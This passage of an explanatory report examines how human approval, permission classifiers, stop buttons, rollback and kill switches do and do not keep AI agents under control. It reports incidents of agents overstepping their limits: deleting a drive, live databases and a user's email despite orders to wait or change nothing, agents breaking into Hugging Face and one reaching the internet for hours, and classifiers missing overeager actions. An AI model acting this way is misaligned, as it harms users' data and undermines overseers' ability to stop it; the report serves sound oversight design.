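Other users turn off approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who would have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session without automatic approval. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the paper's 290 reports. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

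Controlled studies provide better evidence about attention because the researchers know which requests are bad. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

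The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than an engineer with a live system to protect. Those who answered 50 prompts may also have worked differently from those who answered only a few, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. But even early in a session, more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command.

Participants did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Those asked to approve each action let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3%). Each faced seven such actions, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one, often after dozens of harmless prompts. People may look harder for problems when they are common, so they may miss a larger share of overreaching actions when an agent rarely overreaches.

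Ghanem cites a 2010 research review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that both experts and novices become complacent about automation that is usually right, and that training and instructions do little to prevent this. Ghanem also cites a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which people with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

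### Approval by a classifier

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most human approvals with a classifier. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. The classifier mainly looks for "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, and for mistakes about what an action will affect.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a classifier checks an agent's actions. The harness allows low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, without a classifier check. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they might make a bad action seem justified, and the results of tool calls because they might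 contain an attacker's instructions.

A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons through the case. The agent receives the reason for a block and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the job if it is running unattended.

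Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. Because that sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are overeager. The number 10 is invented, but Anthropic's rates would give roughly these results:

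| | Overeager actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 8 | 40 |
| Allowed | 2 | 9,950 |

Five of every six blocks would be false alarms, though after most of them the agent would only need to try again. The two overeager actions that passed would run without human review. Using the first stage alone would catch about one more overeager action, but it would also block about 850 harmless ones.

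In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Results are much worse when the limits of the user's consent are unclear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that placed authorised and unauthorised targets close together. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 overreaching actions, or 81%, and blocked 19.8% of harmless ones. Some overreaching actions never reached the classifier, but auto mode still missed 70.3% of those in the categories the classifier reviews. Anthropic's 17% figure comes from overeager actions in ordinary work, so the two results do not conflict. The stress test suggests that operators should test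 a classifier on the borderline cases their own agents are likely to meet.

In Anthropic's study of professional testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), far more than the testers did, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it allowed. But these commands were clearly dangerous, and an overeager action can look like sensible problem-solving. The comparison also doesn't count false alarms, so a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%.

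Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because Anthropic did not assign users to a mode at random, and a model graded the harm.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Auto mode is a soft limit because its classifier can fail to recognise even the actions it is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside address.

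### Making human review more effective

The most direct remedy for fatigue is to ask less often and only about actions that matter. Reviewing 10,000 requests at 15 seconds each would take nearly 42 hours. If a classifier sent a person only the 48 actions it blocked in the example above, that person could spend five minutes on each and finish in four hours. About one request in six would be a real problem, instead of one in 1,000. The decline among Anthropic's testers supports this remedy only indirectly. Claude Code's sandbox reduced the number of prompts, but this does not show whether users read the remaining ones more carefully.

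Operators can also give reviewers a summary that has the same fields in the same order each time and includes evidence from outside the agent. For the broken lamp, that evidence could include the order record and the customer's photograph. Ghanem would add the machine's uncertainty and the limits that apply to the action. The agent's written reasoning is a poor substitute because, as IMDA warns, it may not accurately explain what the agent did. The reports of uninformative prompts show why reviewers need better summaries, but they don't measure how many mistakes better summaries would prevent.

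Ghanem cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on an AI system's wrong advice when the design made them think before accepting it. In one such design, people give their own judgement before they see the system's answer. The refund supervisor could similarly read the complaint and choose an amount before seeing the agent's proposal. However, the study concerned AI advice rather than a queue of agent actions.

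Another remedy is to slip test cases into the queue, such as a second refund for an order that the company has already refunded. The harness must ensure that approving one has no effect. In Anthropic's study, for instance, only the text of the prompt changed. Test cases let the operator measure directly what share of bad requests a reviewer catches, but collecting enough results takes time. A reviewer who handles 200 requests a day, with one test case per hundred, will see ten in a working week. Catching eight of them would be consistent with a true rate from about 50% to 95%.

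Ghanem also expects test cases to keep reviewers alert, citing Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that people regained vigilance when a machine's reliability varied. Anthropic's study shows that test cases can measure attention, but it did not test whether using them regularly improves attention.

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, how quickly they respond, and which reviewers' decisions differ sharply from the others'. The rejection rate means little without a measured error rate. Very short response times are easier to interpret, because someone who approves a request in two seconds cannot have read a page of evidence. These measures can reveal poor review, but IMDA cites no trial in which tracking them made reviewers more careful.

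### When approval counts as oversight

Ghanem argues that an operator should not count a person as oversight if that person cannot review the action properly. The reviewer must be given more time than a competent person would need to decide.

Reviewers also need to know the work well enough to do it without the agent, and to practise it regularly to keep that ability. IMDA gives the example of people who use agents to write software but lack the engineering knowledge to judge the code. In another IMDA case study, the recruitment software company X0PA leaves shortlisting and final selection to human recruiters. It shows them the reasons for the agent's rankings and trains them to recognise cases that the agent may misjudge, such as unusual career paths.

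Finally, the reviewer needs real authority to refuse. A supervisor whose bonus depends on how many refunds the team completes each hour may be allowed to reject one but has a reason not to. Ghanem therefore wants reviewers to be independent of the team that builds or runs the models, and operators to time how long it takes to stop the agent in drills.

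## Stopping, taking over and undoing

An agent can carry on with the rest of its job after a reviewer refuses one action. The operator also needs ways to stop the whole job, hand it to a person or repair any damage, especially when the agent has already done something that no rule or reviewer caught.

### Five kinds of override

Suppose the refund agent has started paying some customers twice. The company has five ways to intervene.

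| Override | What it does | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent takes no new actions but keeps its place in the job | Deadlines keep running, and the facts may change before the agent resumes |
| Stop | The job ends | Some customers have their money and others are still waiting |
| Human takeover | A clerk finishes the refunds | The clerk has to find out what the agent has already done |
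| Withdrawal of credentials | The payment system rejects the agent's requests | The agent can still do anything that needs no credential |
| Rollback | The company restores an earlier state | Money and messages that have left the company's own systems |

Feng and colleagues classify both pausing and stopping as interruption. In a takeover, the user takes direct control of the agent's working environment or of some of its steps. If a clerk starts issuing refunds without first pausing the agent, both could pay the same customer.

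Withdrawing a credential can restrict an agent much less than stopping it. The company could block refunds and still let the agent answer questions about delivery dates. Many products have no such middle setting. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes how Figma, a design software company, switched off an entire AI feature after it kept reproducing Apple's weather app.

A company can also withdraw an agent's credentials when it can't reach the agent itself, for example because the agent runs on a vendor's servers. However, some systems check only whether a credential has expired, so they keep accepting a withdrawn one until it expires. If credentials last ten minutes, the agent can use a withdrawn one for at most ten minutes.

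Rollback depends on what the agent's action left intact. A user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear temporary files from one project, and it deleted an entire drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed. In another incident, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not put them back. Operators have to prepare for rollback before the agent starts, for instance by keeping backups that the agent has no permission to delete.

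### What happens after a stop command

Suppose the refund agent has started three sub-agents to share its work. One checks orders, one sends payments and one emails customers. A supervisor notices the double payments and presses a stop button.

1. The command goes to the harness, which marks the job as stopped. The harness sends the model no further input and discards any tool call that the model was still writing.
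2. The harness passes the stop to the three sub-agents. It can do this only if it has a record of them, so every sub-agent should carry the identity of the job that started it. If one runs on another company's system, the operator may have to withdraw its credentials instead.
3. The harness cancels whatever is still waiting, including emails that an agent has scheduled for tomorrow morning.
4. The harness asks the bank about payments that it has sent but the bank has not confirmed. Some will have gone through. If staff assume that an unconfirmed payment failed and send it again, they create another double payment.
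5. Staff use the log to sort out work left half done. One customer may have received the money without an email, and another may have an email promising money that never left.
6. A person decides whether to finish the job, reverse it or start again. The job should not restart by itself when the computer does, and any approvals from before the stop need checking again.

Feng and colleagues point out that designers have to choose between aborting at once and letting the agent finish its current step. Aborting is better if the agent is paying the wrong person, but finishing is often better if it is changing several linked records, because a partial change can leave them inconsistent.

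Some actions continue no matter what the harness does. An Australian telecoms company's bot repeatedly sent technicians to sites by mistake, and kept doing so while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the bot could not recall technicians who had already left. In Liu and colleagues' self-driving laboratory, the emergency stop overrides both the agent's permission to act and the approved campaign, but operations already in progress remain under the laboratory's control.

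### Why a message to the agent is not a stop button

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent kept deleting email belonging to Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's Superintelligence Labs. She had come to trust the agent after it performed well on a small test inbox, according to The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire*. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, and told it not to act until she said so.

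The real inbox was much larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job fills the window, the harness compresses older text into a summary. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that Yue's order to wait was part of the ordinary chat, so compression could lose it. The agent kept its main task of cleaning up the inbox and began deleting emails.

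Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop, in different words each time, but the deletions continued. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes. She ran to the computer hosting the agent and shut down its processes.

Her orders to wait and to stop were soft limits, since each depended on the model reading a message and acting on it. Such limits can fail if the model is in the middle of a long series of actions when the message arrives, or if the model itself has gone wrong. Shutting down the processes worked because it did not depend on the model doing anything.

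Readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a message containing only the word "stop". If so, ordinary software would recognise the word and end the task without involving the model. A stop sent through the chat can therefore be a hard limit if the harness intercepts it. But the user has to know the exact word, and a frightened user is more likely to type a sentence, which goes to the model like any other message. A button labelled "stop" avoids this problem because the user doesn't have to type anything.

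Afterwards, the agent wrote a rule into its permanent memory requiring it to present a plan and get consent before any bulk action. This rule would survive compression, but it is still a soft limit. Withholding permission to delete would have protected the inbox even if the model had lost every instruction.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that the agent "irreversibly deleted" more than 200 emails, while The Indian Express reports that it put hundreds in the trash or the archive. Email services usually let users recover such messages for a time, so the permanent loss may have been smaller than the first account suggests.

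### How often control fails

Yue's case is one of 695 in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a November 2026 study led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. They used two public databases of AI incidents, which held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for records tagged "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each against its news reports and excluded 255, mostly because no real agent was involved, no harm occurred, or the failure did not arise between the agent and a person.

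To see what the search had missed, the researchers read 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over. Of these, 23 (8.2%) belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 incidents in all. None of the 23 showed a new kind of failure.

The researchers classed an incident as low autonomy if a person took part in each contribution the system made, and as high autonomy if the agent took the lead. Four of their twelve kinds of failure concern stopping and undoing. The percentages below are shares of all incidents at each autonomy level, and one incident can appear in several rows.

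| Failure | Total | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| The user sees the problem but has no time to act | 60 | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Nobody can undo or properly remedy the harm | 42 | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

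The figure of 45 in the first row counts all the low-autonomy cases. The researchers write that control in these cases "most often" failed through the same means that people used to instruct the system, but they did not count those failures separately, so their number is unknown.

Such failures also occurred at high autonomy. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database after the company's founder had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Like Yue's, his prohibition was a text instruction to the model.

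The researchers draw no conclusions from differences between the two groups, because the databases contain only publicly reported incidents. Most of the high-autonomy cases are also recent, so the products involved are newer as well as more autonomous. Even so, the second row is as expected, since an agent that takes many actions between its user's visits can finish a harmful one before the user returns.

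### How much an agent does before it stops

An operator can estimate how many actions an agent will take between the start of a fault and the moment the agent stops:

actions = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop) + actions already in progress

Suppose the refund agent takes 30 actions a minute. The supervisor needs 60 seconds to notice the fault and 30 to decide what to do, and the stop takes 10 seconds to work. The agent takes 50 actions in those 100 seconds. If it had also sent three payments that the bank was still processing, the total would be 53.

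Halving the time to detect a problem would prevent 15 actions, whereas halving the time to stop the agent would prevent only two or three. The company could also make the agent pause automatically when a monitor raises an alarm, and let the supervisor decide afterwards. That would prevent another 15 actions, but every false alarm would interrupt the work.

The harness can also delay actions. If it holds each refund for two minutes before sending it to the bank, a stop after 100 seconds can cancel all 50. This works only if the fault is visible while the refunds are still queued. If the company learns about double payments from its customers, it has already sent the money.

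The formula counts actions rather than harm, and some faults cause serious harm in very few actions. A coding agent running in Cursor, a programming tool, deleted the live database of the company PocketOS and the backups stored with it in about nine seconds. The agent used an access token that the company had obtained to manage web domains but that also allowed deletion. No supervisor could have noticed the deletion, decided to stop it and pressed a button in that time, so only a limit on the token or an automatic override could have prevented the loss.

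### Handing control to a simpler system

Engineers of aircraft, vehicles and industrial plants use a method of automatic override called runtime assurance. The computer scientist Lui Sha described its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better, but nobody can prove it is always safe. A second controller is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. A monitor watches the system and hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident.

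The method depends on two sets of states. The safe set contains every state in which nothing unacceptable has happened. The recoverable set is smaller and contains only the states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. The switching condition is:

switch if the system could leave the recoverable set before the simple controller can take over

Take a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The car is in the safe set as long as it has not hit the obstacle. Its braking distance is:

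20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres

The car is in the recoverable set only while the obstacle is more than 40 metres away. At 30 metres it is still undamaged, but no controller can brake in time to avoid a collision.

Suppose the monitor and the brakes together need half a second to react. The car covers 10 metres in that time, so the monitor has to switch when the obstacle is 50 metres away. If the complex controller might accelerate during the half second, the margin has to be larger.

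With this arrangement, engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller. The complex controller could even be a neural network that nobody fully understands. But the guarantee fails if the monitor does not detect the obstacle or if the road is too icy for the braking that the engineers assumed. A very cautious monitor also takes over so often that the better, complex controller rarely drives.

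### Safe fallbacks for office work and aid deliveries

An AI agent can replace the complex controller in this design. The refund agent's simple controller could be a fixed procedure that queues every request for staff. A monitor could switch to it when the price data is out of date or the daily total rises unusually fast.

Office software, however, changes abruptly, whereas a car approaches an obstacle gradually. A single tool call can delete a healthy database. The monitor therefore has to check, before each action runs, whether the company could still recover afterwards. If the agent deletes a database, the company stays in the recoverable set as long as a tested backup exists somewhere the agent cannot reach. The company leaves that set when the agent deletes the last backup, even though the live database still works and nobody has noticed any harm.

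The recoverable set is also harder to define for an AI agent than for a car, whose speed can be measured and braking distance calculated. No equation predicts the consequences of a misleading email to a customer, and no sensor detects that the customer has relied on it to sign a lease. The company can check narrower conditions, such as whether a payment can still be cancelled, and treat everything else as beyond recovery.

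A simpler procedure to fall back on may also no longer exist. Dayos, for example, retired its old help-desk software when it brought in its agent. If a company in that position stops its agent, its engineers have to handle the routine tickets, so it needs enough engineers who still know how.

Stopping at the roadside is usually an acceptable fallback for a self-driving car, though not in a tunnel or on a level crossing. Office work often has no equivalent place to stop. If a company halts a payroll agent on the morning of payday, it prevents wrong payments but also blocks correct ones, and employees may miss their rent. A better fallback might be to repeat last month's salary payments and correct the differences later.

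Aid deliveries are even harder to stop safely. If an operator stops an agent that directs trucks carrying vaccines to several clinics, the trucks might wait where they are, return to the depot or continue to the last clinic on their lists. The vaccines keep warming while a truck waits, so waiting is less cautious than it looks. If the cool boxes last 48 hours and the depot is six hours away, turning back saves the vaccines only if the truck does so within the first 42 hours. The road to the depot may also have closed since the truck left. The right fallback therefore differs between trucks and changes during the day, and a stopped truck can leave the recoverable set while it waits.

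Stopping an agent is dangerous when people depend on the work continuing, as with emergency dispatch, or when the agent is halfway through a physical process. An agent that has closed one valve in a water network and not yet opened another may have to open the second before it stops. An easily triggered stop also gives attackers a way to shut down the service. For these systems, the operator should decide in advance what happens after a stop at each stage of the job, who will take over, and how long they can manage without the agent.

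### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and detect anomalies. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias.

Under the same article, a person must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. A person must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the operator to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

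Because the Act refers to a safe state, a stop button is not sufficient by itself. The provider and operator must work out what a safe state would be for a payroll or a dispatch service, since the Act does not define one. The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". It also sets no maximum time for a stop, so a control that takes ten minutes could satisfy the wording in one setting and be useless in another.

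The right to reverse an output under Article 14 suits systems that give a score or recommendation, which a person can set aside before anyone acts on it. An agent's output may instead be a completed payment, which the article cannot make reversible, so an operator that wants to be able to undo an agent's actions needs drafts, delays or tested backups. A stop that depended on the model following a chat message would be hard to defend under Article 14, although the article does not specify where in the software the stop must act.

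### OpenAI's shutdown measures

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set a time limit for responding to suspicious activity flagged by its automated monitors. It expects the responsible teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm. In August, this monitoring covered training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool use by the newer model Astra. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

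An agent taking 30 actions a minute could take 900 in the thirty minutes allowed for pausing it. OpenAI told members of Congress in a letter dated 2 September that it was developing systems to shut down activity automatically, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*.

Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that, later that month, an agent in training reached the internet and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. This is five times the 30-minute limit, but the limit starts only at the alert, which may have come late. At 30 actions a minute, the agent could have taken 4,500 actions in that time.

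In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's access to its model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Control Room gives each job an identity number, which the job sends with every request for model output. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. When a monitoring system or a researcher orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the model produces nothing more for it.

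The stop takes effect within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the software stores recent permissions instead of checking every request, and OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. OpenAI placed the control where the model runs because researchers' programs are too numerous and change too often for a stop inside each one to be reliable. An ordinary company could do the same by sending all its agents' model requests through one gateway.

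According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a second model watches each advanced model during training and can order the stop itself. This would remove the human decision from the exposure formula. The 35 seconds taken to stop a model is less than half a percent of two and a half hours, and the same kind of monitor detected the September incident, so the main gain would come from acting on its alarms sooner.

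CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research program may continue running after Control Room cuts off its access to the model. A script that an agent has already started could presumably keep sending requests, so the operator may also have to shut down the sandbox. OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

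If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests until it recovers, which engineers call failing closed. This suits a research laboratory, where an interruption wastes time and computing power. In an ambulance service, the same design would make the dispatch agent unavailable because of a fault outside the agent.

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", according to Financial Express' *AI kill switch coming soon?*. It would also require developers of especially powerful systems to keep the technical ability to suspend them or shut them down. If a developer shut down a model that many companies use, every agent running on it would stop at once, including any that an emergency service relied on. The operator of such a service therefore needs a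 fallback that does not use the same model.

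## What fixed limits cost in a crisis

When lives depend on an agent's work, stopping it can do more harm than its mistakes would. Any other limit written for ordinary conditions may also do harm in a crisis, by blocking an action that would help or permitting one that has become dangerous.

SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by a group of European science academies for the European Commission, distinguishes emergencies from crises. Emergencies recur regularly enough for professionals to prepare a response to each type. A crisis threatens the basic functioning or values of a society and demands an immediate response under deep uncertainty. Limits written in advance suit emergencies better than crises, because whoever wrote them has probably seen a similar emergency before.

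### How a flood defeats limits written in advance

Suppose a county relief service uses an agent to direct trucks carrying water, food and medicine. The agent's limits have worked well for two years of ordinary deliveries, but then a river floods half the county.

| What the flood changes | Limit written beforehand | Useful act it can block | Harmful act it can permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody foresaw the conditions | Trucks may use only listed roads | Taking a farm track that is the only dry way in | Taking a listed road that the water has undermined |
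| Data goes stale | The county database must show the road as open | Using a road that crews reopened an hour ago | Crossing a bridge that collapsed an hour ago |
| Communications fail | Every new order needs permission from a central server | Any change of route while the network is down | Following an old permission that headquarters has cancelled |
| Approvers are absent | The duty coordinator must approve trips outside the county | Taking medicine to the nearest hospital, just over the boundary | A bad trip that an inexperienced stand-in approves |
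| Authority moves | Only county managers may instruct the agent | An order from the regional commander who has taken over | An order from a manager who is no longer in charge |
| Delay becomes harmful | Purchases wait two hours for a check | Hiring boats before other agencies take them | None, since this limit only delays |

Most of these limits allow some harmful actions and block some useful ones, so making them stricter only changes which mistakes the service makes. If the agent may use only roads that somebody has checked in the last 30 minutes, it will avoid more collapsed bridges, but it will also be barred from every road that nobody has had time to inspect. Even recent data may leave out what the agent most needs to know. SAPEA points out that satellite images can show the extent of a flood but not how many people are trapped without safe drinking water.

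A limit based on the agent's own confidence is especially likely to permit harm. For example, the service might let the agent act alone whenever it is at least 90% sure of a route. According to SAPEA, AI models work best on hazards that occur often and in similar settings, and they may be overconfident when new data differs from their training data. The agent could therefore pass the 90% test most easily in unfamiliar conditions, where its confidence is least justified. Newer weather models can predict certain rare tropical cyclones, which is some progress on this problem. SAPEA also recommends combining AI forecasts with traditional ones, which are often better at predicting events unlike those in the past.

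When communications fail, a truck either keeps its last permission or loses it, depending on the default the operator chose earlier. Removing permission, as OpenAI's Control Room does when it fails, could leave a truck of medicine waiting at a junction as the water rises. The driver can still use her own judgement, but a delivery drone has nobody on board to do so.

A better rule helps less when authority shifts. SAPEA notes that the classic models of automation assume one operator and a stable setting, whereas a crisis involves many people and machines. Automating more of the work can then make the response worse, because people lose track of the situation and coordination breaks down. The relief service can attach permissions to a role, such as "incident commander", instead of a named manager. But somebody still has to record in the software who holds that role, and several agencies may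 disagree about that in the first hours.

### What AI does in emergency work now

Most AI in emergency work analyses information and leaves the action to people. SAPEA classes weather forecasting and satellite image analysis as established uses, and decision-support agents as experimental. Several tools also draft reports or answer questions in the field, and their failures show how well limits set in advance work there.

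Data Friendly Space, a non-profit organisation, runs GANNET SituationHub, which uses a language model to summarise crisis reports for aid workers. *Beyond the algorithm*, by Mahanta and Johnson, describes how the system performed after an earthquake struck Myanmar in March 2025. The system can draw only on sources that people have selected, a form of allowlist. It still took in government propaganda, because the propaganda was worded and laid out like ordinary crisis reporting. The Myanmar Information Management Unit noticed the propaganda during a manual review, and staff then excluded it from the analysis. In another case, the system cited a document from UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, but took the information from a similar report about Cameroon.

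In the Occupied Palestinian Territories, the system combined information about Gaza and the West Bank, which hid how severe conditions were in Gaza and misrepresented what people in the West Bank needed. Staff corrected this by making the system report on each governorate separately. No limit on the system's actions would have caught the error, because the system was doing its assigned task of writing a summary. Mahanta and Johnson now recommend closer human review for output that directly informs policy or the allocation of aid, and lighter review for background information. Their account is the organisation's own and gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

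The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, has tested AI on Signpost, its information service for people affected by crises. In early pilots, the answers met its quality standards about 75% of the time. Staff productivity rose by nearly 70%, but a person had to review each answer before sharing it. The organisation then built a platform for making agents with narrower roles and stricter safeguards, and has piloted them in eight countries. Some assist staff, while others communicate directly with the public. The organisation says these programmes are still unproven. Poor answers can do more harm here than in a shop's chatbot, because a refugee who gets the wrong address for a clinic may not be able to afford a second journey.

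iMMAP, another humanitarian organisation, has piloted an "AI Situation Room". Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner (2026), in *From Data to Decisions*, describe an agent that scans sources, compares the evidence, proposes alternative interpretations and gives each a level of confidence. Human analysts check its work at critical stages. They report that the system reduced mental overload and made judgements easier to trace, but their conference abstract gives no measurements. The design does address a real danger in crisis reporting, which is that a fluent summary can hide how little anybody knows.

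Many aid workers use AI without any predefined limits from their employers. *The humanitarian AI paradox* (Van der Boor and van der Boor, 2026) cites research in which 70% of aid workers reported using AI every week, while fewer than a quarter of organisations had a formal AI strategy. Most staff relied on commercial services such as ChatGPT and Claude. Organisations that have set no limits would first have to find out how their staff already use AI before choosing between tight and loose ones.

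Human review does not reliably fill the gap. SAPEA observes that operators of the crisis tools it considers do not consistently require human involvement or test it under stress. It also finds no evidence yet on how much human control different crisis uses need. An operator who sets such a limit today therefore relies on judgement and on experience from other fields.

### An experiment on disaster decisions

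The clearest numbers come from *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025), which compared a prototype software agent with 61 people who had experienced disasters. The agent learned by trial and error to choose from a short list of answers and was not built on a language model.

Each scenario was a chain of five decisions. The agent or person first judged whether a social media post was informative about a disaster, then what kind of humanitarian need or effort it showed, and then how severe the damage was. The last two decisions were about damage in a satellite image and in a drone image. At each step, a classifier gave the agent a confidence score for every possible answer. The agent could answer or ask for more data. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost five, and a request for data lost one.

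| Who decided | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The trained agent | 88% |
| A simple program that always took the classifier's top answer | 82% |
| 61 people, without the classifier's scores | 63.3% |

Dcruz and colleagues report that the agent was 38.93% more accurate than the people in relative terms, a gap of about 25 percentage points. Most of that gap comes from the classifiers, since the simple program was already almost 19 points ahead of the people. Training the agent added only about six points.

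The participants did not see the classifier's scores, so the experiment compares software with unaided humans and does not show how well a coordinator would do with those scores. Of the 61 participants, only 12 were stakeholders in rescue or relief operations, while 30 were volunteers and 19 were disaster victims. The team recruited them through social media and personal contacts. They labelled archived posts and images on a website, not during a live emergency.

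The agent was also tested on items from the same collections used to train it, though not the same items, and its social media posts came from seven disasters in 2017. A new kind of disaster would probably be harder. Even on these test items, the drone classifier found only 47% of the cases labelled as destroyed buildings.

Small error rates also compound over a chain of decisions. If an agent has an 88% chance of getting each of five decisions right, and the errors are independent, it will get all five right only about 53% of the time (0.88⁵). Dcruz and colleagues report a much better result, a perfect score of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios. That would make the average score at least about 4.6, but they report an average of 1.4. The two figures cannot both be correct, so the count of perfect scores is poor evidence that the agent could handle a whole chain alone.

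People asked for more data in about 10% of decisions, but the trained agent never did. Asking gave the agent a different record instead of more detail about the same one, so it had little reason to learn to ask. A relief agent with the same habit would send the truck without first calling the village. Dcruz and colleagues consider safety mechanisms for irreversible decisions essential before any practical use.

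### When a cyberattack outruns the reviewer

The case for letting an agent act first is stronger in cybersecurity. Suppose an intruder is copying 300 files a minute from a company's network. If an analyst takes ten minutes to read the alert and approve a response, the intruder will have copied 3,000 files. An agent that disconnects the infected laptop within five seconds would limit that to 25.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that link warning signs, anticipate an attacker's next move and start to contain the attack in near real time. Commercial assistants such as Microsoft Security Copilot already help staff sort suspicious emails and respond to incidents. The survey puts the worldwide shortage of security workers at almost four million, so at many organisations, incidents that aren't handled automatically wait a long time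 for a person. It also warns that most current controls were designed for short-lived or narrow systems, or for systems with a person in the loop.

Containment is easier to authorise in advance than most disaster work because the operator can often undo it. An operator can reconnect a healthy laptop in minutes, but if the agent disconnects a hospital's patient records or the controls of a water pump, people may come to harm before anyone restores the connection. An attacker who knows that the agent responds automatically could also fake an intrusion to make it disconnect the hospital's systems.

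The operator can therefore set a different limit for each type of equipment. The agent may isolate any office laptop immediately, but it must ask before it touches a server that patients depend on. While it waits for an answer, it might block one suspicious connection to that server and leave the others open. Lazer and colleagues also cite a proposal to give each agent only one stage of the defence, such as detection or recovery, which keeps each agent's action space small.

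These limits are just as fixed as the ones that failed in the flood, but they hold up better because their designers expected an attack and planned for its speed. They still depend on the attack resembling the one the designers expected.

### Forty reroutes an hour

The choice is less clear for the relief service. Suppose its agent proposes 40 route changes an hour, and the only coordinator needs five minutes to review each one, so she can review only 12 an hour. The queue grows by 28 an hour. After three hours, 84 proposals are waiting, and the last will wait seven hours (84 ÷ 12). By then the river will have changed which roads are passable, so even if she reviews the proposal carefully, she could send a truck the wrong way.

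The service could instead let small, reversible reroutes proceed without review. If 32 of the 40 qualify, the coordinator judges only eight an hour. These figures and the 5% error rate are illustrative.

| | Review every reroute | Review only the serious ones |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals sent to the coordinator each hour | 40 | 8 |
| Time available for each review | 5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Proposals waiting after three hours | 84 | 0 |
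| Wait for the last proposal | 7 hours | Minutes |
| Wrong reroutes that nobody reviews, per hour | 0 | 1.6 |

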